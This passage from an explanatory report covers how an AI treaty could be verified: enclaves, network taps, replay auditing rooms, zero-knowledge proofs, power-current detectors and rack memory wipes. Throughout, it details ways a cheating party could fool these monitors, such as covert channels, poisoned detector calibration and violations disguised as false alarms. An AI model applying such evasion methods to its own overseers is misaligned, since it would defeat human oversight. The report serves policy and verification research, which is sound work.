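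The argument for starting early is stronger, provided the treaty limits reliance on the early system. Enclave reports could count as one piece of evidence, alongside inspections and replay of sampled work, but only until a fixed date. After that date, chips without stronger protection would have to be switched off, as the draft treaty already requires for hardware that inspectors cannot verify. A prover that delayed the upgrade would lose the use of its chips. This would discourage delay, although both governments could still agree to postpone the deadline.

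Some early steps would remain useful whatever hardware the states chose later. The states could record where new chips go and start guarding them on delivery, before an owner has time to extract their keys. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million over several years. A stolen key could defeat that check, but the network would cost far less than replacing chips.

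### Who would pay

Research is the affordable part, since the money Ammann and Dalrymple want for a prototype would buy only about 1,000 H100s. A single government could fund the prototype before any treaty existed and publish the design for rivals to examine.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what the modules would cost to build and install. Petrie and Aarne guess that data-centre owners might tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent with support from the highest levels. For 4 million H100s, counting only the price of the chips, those increases come to $1.2–2.4 billion, $6 billion and $24 billion.

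Barnett suggests governments could pay for development through their own laboratories and research grants, or require chip makers to include the mechanisms. If required to include them, chip makers would pass much of the cost on to AI chip buyers, including companies that have nothing to do with the treaty. The requirement would also do little for chips already sold, so a government that wanted those retrofitted would probably have to subsidise the work or order the chips' owners to pay.

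Private customers might pay some of the cost, but so far they have not demanded protection against states. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that it is very difficult to persuade chip companies to sacrifice performance for security. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported that NVIDIA had no programme to reward people who found flaws in its products, and that companies with such programmes rarely offered more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw. The same flaw might be worth far more to a state that could use it to break a treaty unnoticed.

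Commercial pressure can still improve security a great deal. In the early to mid-2010s, people could often break the iPhone's restrictions on what software it runs. By 2024, the publicly known methods worked only on phones whose software was several years out of date. This is encouraging for enclaves, although this record doesn't cover methods that governments keep secret.

The most promising source of private demand for tamper-resistant hardware is the fear of losing model weights. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop such hardware to protect their weights. A company that runs a model in its own building can rely partly on guards, but one that sends its weights to a data centre owned by a foreign company or government needs hardware that the owner can't tamper with. A treaty verifier needs something very similar, and if the data centre's owner is a state, the standard of protection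 may have to be similar too.

The company would still pay only to protect its own model, so the treaty parties would have to pay for whatever else verification requires, including a count of all other work on the chips and a design that a rival government could take apart.

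## Verification without a chip both states trust

Commercial enclaves and dedicated modules both require two rival states to trust the same device. The verifier must trust its reports, and the prover must trust it to keep secrets. In a June 2026 working paper, Cankaya advises researchers to stop pursuing processors that could satisfy both states, partly because the nuclear laboratories never managed it and partly because hidden changes to a chip are hard to find. On this view, whether to use commercial or dedicated chips is the wrong question, since both depend on *mutual trust*. The alternative is *unilateral trust*, in which each state relies only on its own processors and uses them to check the other's.

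Cankaya also separates recording the evidence from judging it. Simple devices record everything as it happens, and powerful computers examine a small random sample later.

### One request, from the tap to the verdict

Suppose a treaty allows only approved models, and a user asks a model a question. The question travels by optical fibre to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips with no other permitted connection to the outside. A *network tap* on the fibre copies everything that passes. Only the verifier has to rely on this tap.

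The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets without interpreting the contents, and sends out only the hashes. The hashes leave on a fibre that splits in two, so both states receive the same ones. The prover has its own copy of the traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The prover keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which question, answer or file.

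At this stage the verifier has learned nothing about the question, but the prover can no longer change the record.

Months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and this question is among them. The prover must bring the original traffic into an auditing room, a small group of computers in its own data centre. Cankaya wants at least three computers, all from different suppliers: one trusted by the prover, one trusted by the verifier and one from a third party. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes and then runs the declared model on the question again, a step called *replay*. If the model gives the recorded answer, software checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the treaty allowed this use of it.

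The computers then compare results. If they agree that nothing is wrong, the room releases little more than the hashes it checked. A prover that cannot produce the original traffic fails the check. If the replay gives a different answer, either the declaration was false or something broke, and the parties have to investigate. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room. The verifier could still make its computer disagree on purpose to signal a single bit, so the parties would agree beforehand on how many such faults to tolerate.

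Checking a recorded answer by rerunning a large model takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to inspect fully. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted computer control a fast untrusted one. The small computer sends the question to the fast one but withholds the recorded answer, so a doctored GPU cannot simply copy it. The small computer then compares the new answer with the recorded one. An ordinary commercial GPU can therefore rerun the model, with or without an enclave.

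### Glass, lasers and one-way links

Both states still have to trust the parts that control where data goes, so Cankaya makes those parts as simple as possible. The simplest optical splitter is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no circuits that could hide a trojan, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If a proper inspection would destroy the splitter, the parties can swap in another and take the first to a laboratory.

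The verifier's challenges enter the auditing room through a *data diode*, a link that carries data in only one direction. The sending end has a laser and no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector and no laser. The prover uses splitters to watch for any light travelling backwards.

The verifier's tap could hide stolen data in the timing or colour of the light pulses that carry the hashes. The prover therefore converts the pulses into electrical signals and sends them out again with fresh light, at times of its own choosing. Because the prover could change the hashes in this step, another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the tap, which compares it with the hashes it sent.

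### Dedicated hardware by another route

This design needs neither a chip that both states trust nor new advanced silicon. But its taps are still purpose-built in much of the usual sense. They do a single job, ideally with fixed circuits and no software, so that nobody can reprogram them.

Cankaya hopes to install the system within weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent and ideally less than 1 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware. Some details in the paper make that look optimistic. A tap would work alongside an *active warden*, a device that removes hidden messages from the labels and timing of data packets. The most advanced one Cankaya knows of is a reprogrammed network switch. A treaty would probably need a version built into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits its buyer configures, and nobody has made such a version. Each tap also needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn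 light into bits, and securing the supply of these processors takes years even when only one state has to trust them.

Unilateral trust also favours states with chip factories. Cankaya would treat any processor as untrusted unless the state relying on it made and assembled it at home. The United States and China can both make simple chips, but many other countries would have to get them from an ally.

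Guards and cameras remain essential, because a second cable could carry traffic around the tap. The prover could also try to send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks jamming and filters could hold such channels below a few kilobits a second, which is much easier than blocking them completely. At one kilobit a second, sending out a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry roughly 60 tokens a second, enough for a secret conversation with the model. The limit therefore works much better against the export of a newly trained model than against the forbidden use of an approved one, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect.

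Training is harder to enclose than inference because the chips in a large training run exchange huge amounts of data. The guarded perimeter might have to surround the whole cluster. Otherwise, the taps would have to sample the very fast links inside the cluster, and the hardware firm Amodo is still testing whether simple splitters work at those speeds.

### How small a sample can be

Cankaya's plan depends on the prover being a covert adversary, an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for a party that might cheat but can be deterred by the risk of exposure. The verifier can therefore leave most of the record unread.

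Suppose the verifier checks one token in a billion, chosen at random, and the prover has falsified a billion tokens. The chance of checking at least one false token is

1 − (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>10<sup>9</sup></sup> ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%.

With three billion false tokens, it rises to 95 per cent. According to Cankaya, 3,000 clean checks are enough to say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of a data centre's records are false, however many records there are.

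A billion missed tokens amount to only a few gigabytes of text. The prover could hide more data if it can also falsify the intermediate results that a model stores after each token. These may take up about 30 kilobytes per token in a large model, so a billion false steps could hide 30 terabytes, as much as 30 copies of a trillion-weight model. The verifier should therefore choose the sampling rate according to how much data a false record could hide.

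Sampling also cannot detect computing that left no record. A rack could use its idle time to train a model in its own memory, and no trace of that work would reach the tap until the rack sent out the result.

### Plan A and the memory of a rack

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to close this gap in Plan A, its proposal for slowing AI development. Lui (2026) explains in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that the group would first verify that monitored chips run only permitted models, and would verify training later. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that verification tools would allow them to reopen.

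Plan A would disconnect the fast network that links racks during training. The slower network also needs a speed limit, since it could otherwise carry much of the same traffic. By a rough estimate, a rack that answers questions in text sends and receives a few megabytes a second, so a cap of 10 megabytes would hardly affect it. Racks that train a model together have to exchange updates as large as the model. For a trillion weights at one byte each, that would take

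10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>7</sup> = 10<sup>5</sup> seconds, or about 28 hours per update.

Developers can partly get round the limits by compressing the updates and sending them less often. Training for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, used updates made 146 times smaller and exchanged them once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion weights, with ten seconds a step, each rack would compute for 5 minutes and then transmit for about 46, making training ten times slower. But Covenant-72B used only 20 groups of chips, and nobody knows how well the method works with thousands. The AI Futures Project hopes that as little as 0.1 per cent of the world's computing power might escape monitoring. To match that, the limits would have to slow training on monitored chips a thousandfold.

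One of Plan A's authors has also pointed out that video needs far more than 10 megabytes a second. If the cap were high enough for incoming video, a small secret data centre could train a model on material that the monitored racks produced, then send back new weights disguised as video.

Plan A would also wipe the racks' memory regularly. The verifier fills the memory with data that cannot be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. A rack that had kept anything else would not have room for all the data. When Amodo tried this, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched, in parts of the solid-state drives that a server cannot normally address. Plan A would keep those drives out of the racks, which might cut the time to 43 minutes.

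A 43-minute wipe may still be too slow. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests wiping the rack every few minutes, to erase each new version of a model before it can be fully uploaded. With the upload speed limit in place, an uncompressed version takes more than a day to upload, so one wipe a day would be enough and would take up 3 per cent of the rack's time. But a compressed update takes only 46 minutes to upload, so the rack would have to spend nearly all its time being wiped to prevent that.

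The Plan A author describes memory wipes as a second line of defence, in case some data escapes through a hidden channel despite the verifier's checks on what the rack sends out. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* guesses that frequent wipes or sufficiently thorough replay would each make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around these measures. The guess excludes the case that matters most for a treaty, in which AI is rapidly speeding up research.

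Lui warns against betting mainly on inference-only verification. Checking training is more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

### What replay costs the prover

Replay brings the prover's secrets into a room with a computer the verifier chose. A hidden channel of one kilobit a second would take 250 years to leak the weights, but only four minutes to leak a 30-kilobyte document, which might be long enough to describe a new training method. The Plan A author accepts that this is a problem, especially for versions of the plan that try to keep more secret, though the default version would make much of this information open anyway. Cankaya says even a few leaked bits could matter, and would guard the auditing room much more strictly than the rest of the data centre. That is practical because the room might hold only three racks.

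The prover could avoid the leak by replaying the work on its own computers, but then the verifier could not see what program ran. One proposed solution is to strictly limit the data that goes into each replay, which might rule out training without revealing the program. A computer needs the approved model and about 2 megabytes of other data to reproduce a million-token answer, but to reproduce one step of training it needs the half-trained model and related records, which come to 10 or 20 terabytes for a very large model.

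Replay also requires an honest prover to get the same answer twice, which is not guaranteed. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a chip keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU may split a long sum differently depending on how many requests it is handling at once.

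Cankaya solves this by recording what determines the order: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. A different kind of computer can then imitate the original arithmetic exactly, as Cankaya demonstrated with Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

Other developers make the order predictable in the first place. The AI company Thinking Machines puts the overhead at 5 per cent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reports "minimal performance overhead". That seems acceptable for answering questions. Training is harder, because each step builds on the previous one and a single unpredictable component, even in the software that supplies the data, can stop the results from matching. An update from a supplier could do the same.

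Cankaya expects AI inspectors to check the replayed answers for forbidden uses of the model, but those inspectors will sometimes be wrong. A cheater could make its violations look like the inspectors' usual false alarms until the verifier got used to ignoring the alarms. One bad sample is strong evidence that an answer did not come from an approved model, but much weaker evidence that somebody used a model for a forbidden purpose.

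### Mathematical proof instead of an auditing room

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement would be that a particular model, whose fingerprint the prover has already shared, produced a particular answer. The prover and verifier each use their own computers to make and check the proof, so no foreign device handles the prover's secrets.

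Such proofs take a great deal of computing. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Sampling still makes them practical. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 of them could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests were false. That share of the fleet is 56 GPUs, enough to exceed MIRI's strict threshold within a year. But a prover that falsified that much every day would face a 95 per cent risk of exposure each day.

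The cost has since fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers from EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and elsewhere. Its main purpose is commercial. People who use a model through another company's service cannot tell whether that company has secretly substituted a cheaper one, and a proof would settle the question. Anthropic adds that such proofs could help to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture of experts, is a common design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token.)

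A prover might set aside 0.1 per cent of its computing power for proofs. In one test on very small models, a proof took a million times as much work as the original computation. At that rate, the prover could prove one token in a billion. If a proof took 95 times as much work, the prover could prove about one token in 95,000. A cheater would then have a 63 per cent chance of being caught after 95,000 false tokens, about the length of a novel.

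Cankaya has since called the working paper's second version outdated because it underestimated how soon these proofs would be practical. The proofs could replace the auditing room, the most cumbersome part of the design, but not the taps, because a proof that one model answered one question doesn't show what else the chips did.

The proofs also depend on software, and earlier systems have had bugs that let a prover prove false statements undetected. Most systems hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, which some companies would rather keep secret. In one experiment, proving a simplified version of the arithmetic took about a tenth of the work, but the small differences in rounding gave the prover enough freedom in choosing tokens to hide about 0.3 bits in each.

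### Listening to the power supply

A verifier can also gather evidence from the electric current a chip draws, without access to any data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, tests whether this current can reveal hidden training. The study used a coil clamped around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 to record 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, answered questions and trained models.

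Earlier studies trained software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. It worked well except on disguises missing from those examples, and in one study the detection rate for such a disguise fell to 43 per cent. The new detector learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, bursts of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes alternated with declared work. The detector found all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

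The weak point is the reference recording, which inspectors have to make on the prover's own chip. They use one part of it to train the detector to recognize declared work and another to set the alarm threshold.

| Reference recording | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|
| All types of declared work | all 188 bursts found | one in 8.8 hours |
| Generating answers only | alarm usually on already | almost constant while the chip is idle |
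| Generating answers only, but idling also used to set the threshold | all 188 bursts missed | none |
| All types, with 90 seconds of training slipped into the threshold recording | one disguised run missed completely | fewer than before |

When alarms are constant, inspectors at least know that something is wrong. In the last two cases, the detector raises no alarm and appears to be working. Inspectors could test it by running some training openly, which would expose the fault in the third case but not in the fourth, where the detector still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training. The 90 seconds had gone into a recording of about 28 minutes, so inspectors would have to control the chip throughout the recording. They would also need recordings from more than one day, because a detector based on a single day's recording flagged 29 per cent of honest work on other days.

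The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and its disguises did not adapt to the detector. A state could disguise its training better. In a separate demonstration, an AI model arranged the arithmetic of a real training run so that the chip's power use traced the outline of a reclining man. A prover with that much control could try to imitate the power pattern of an approved service. It would then have to slow its training or schedule it around that pattern, and produce matching network traffic.

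### An imperfect enclave among other checks

Baker and colleagues organise verification into six largely independent layers. The first consists of security features built into AI chips, including enclaves. The second and third are separate devices attached to the chips, such as network taps and power sensors. The last three depend on people, such as whistle-blowers. Baker and colleagues include both commercial and dedicated hardware, and expect any of it to fail at times.

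Layered checks help most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks would each miss a violation half the time, all three miss it one time in eight. If two of them rely on the same signing key and the prover has stolen it, only the third still works, and it misses half the time.

An enclave can help here because its weaknesses differ from those of a tap or a sensor. A prover with a stolen key can forge a report about any software, but the report would still have to agree with the hashes the verifier already holds and the current in a cable, which the key cannot change. Enclaves also cover work that sampling leaves out. Replay might examine one request in a million, while every server can produce a signed report each time it starts, with little overhead. The report could also list the software versions that a replay needs.

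The two methods conflict in one way. Replay requires the prover to supply the original question and answer, but WhatsApp's enclaves exist to stop Meta from reading them. If such a service were subject to replay, its enclaves would have to store the messages and release them to the auditing room, which would break the promise made to users. Otherwise the verifier would have to rely on the enclave's attestation for that traffic, supported only by evidence such as power readings and the volume of data passing through the tap.

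The verifier can test the enclaves by drawing some of its replay samples from work they have attested. If an enclave reported that an approved model had run but the replay gave a different result, and the parties could rule out a fault, the verifier would have reason to doubt every other report signed with the same key.
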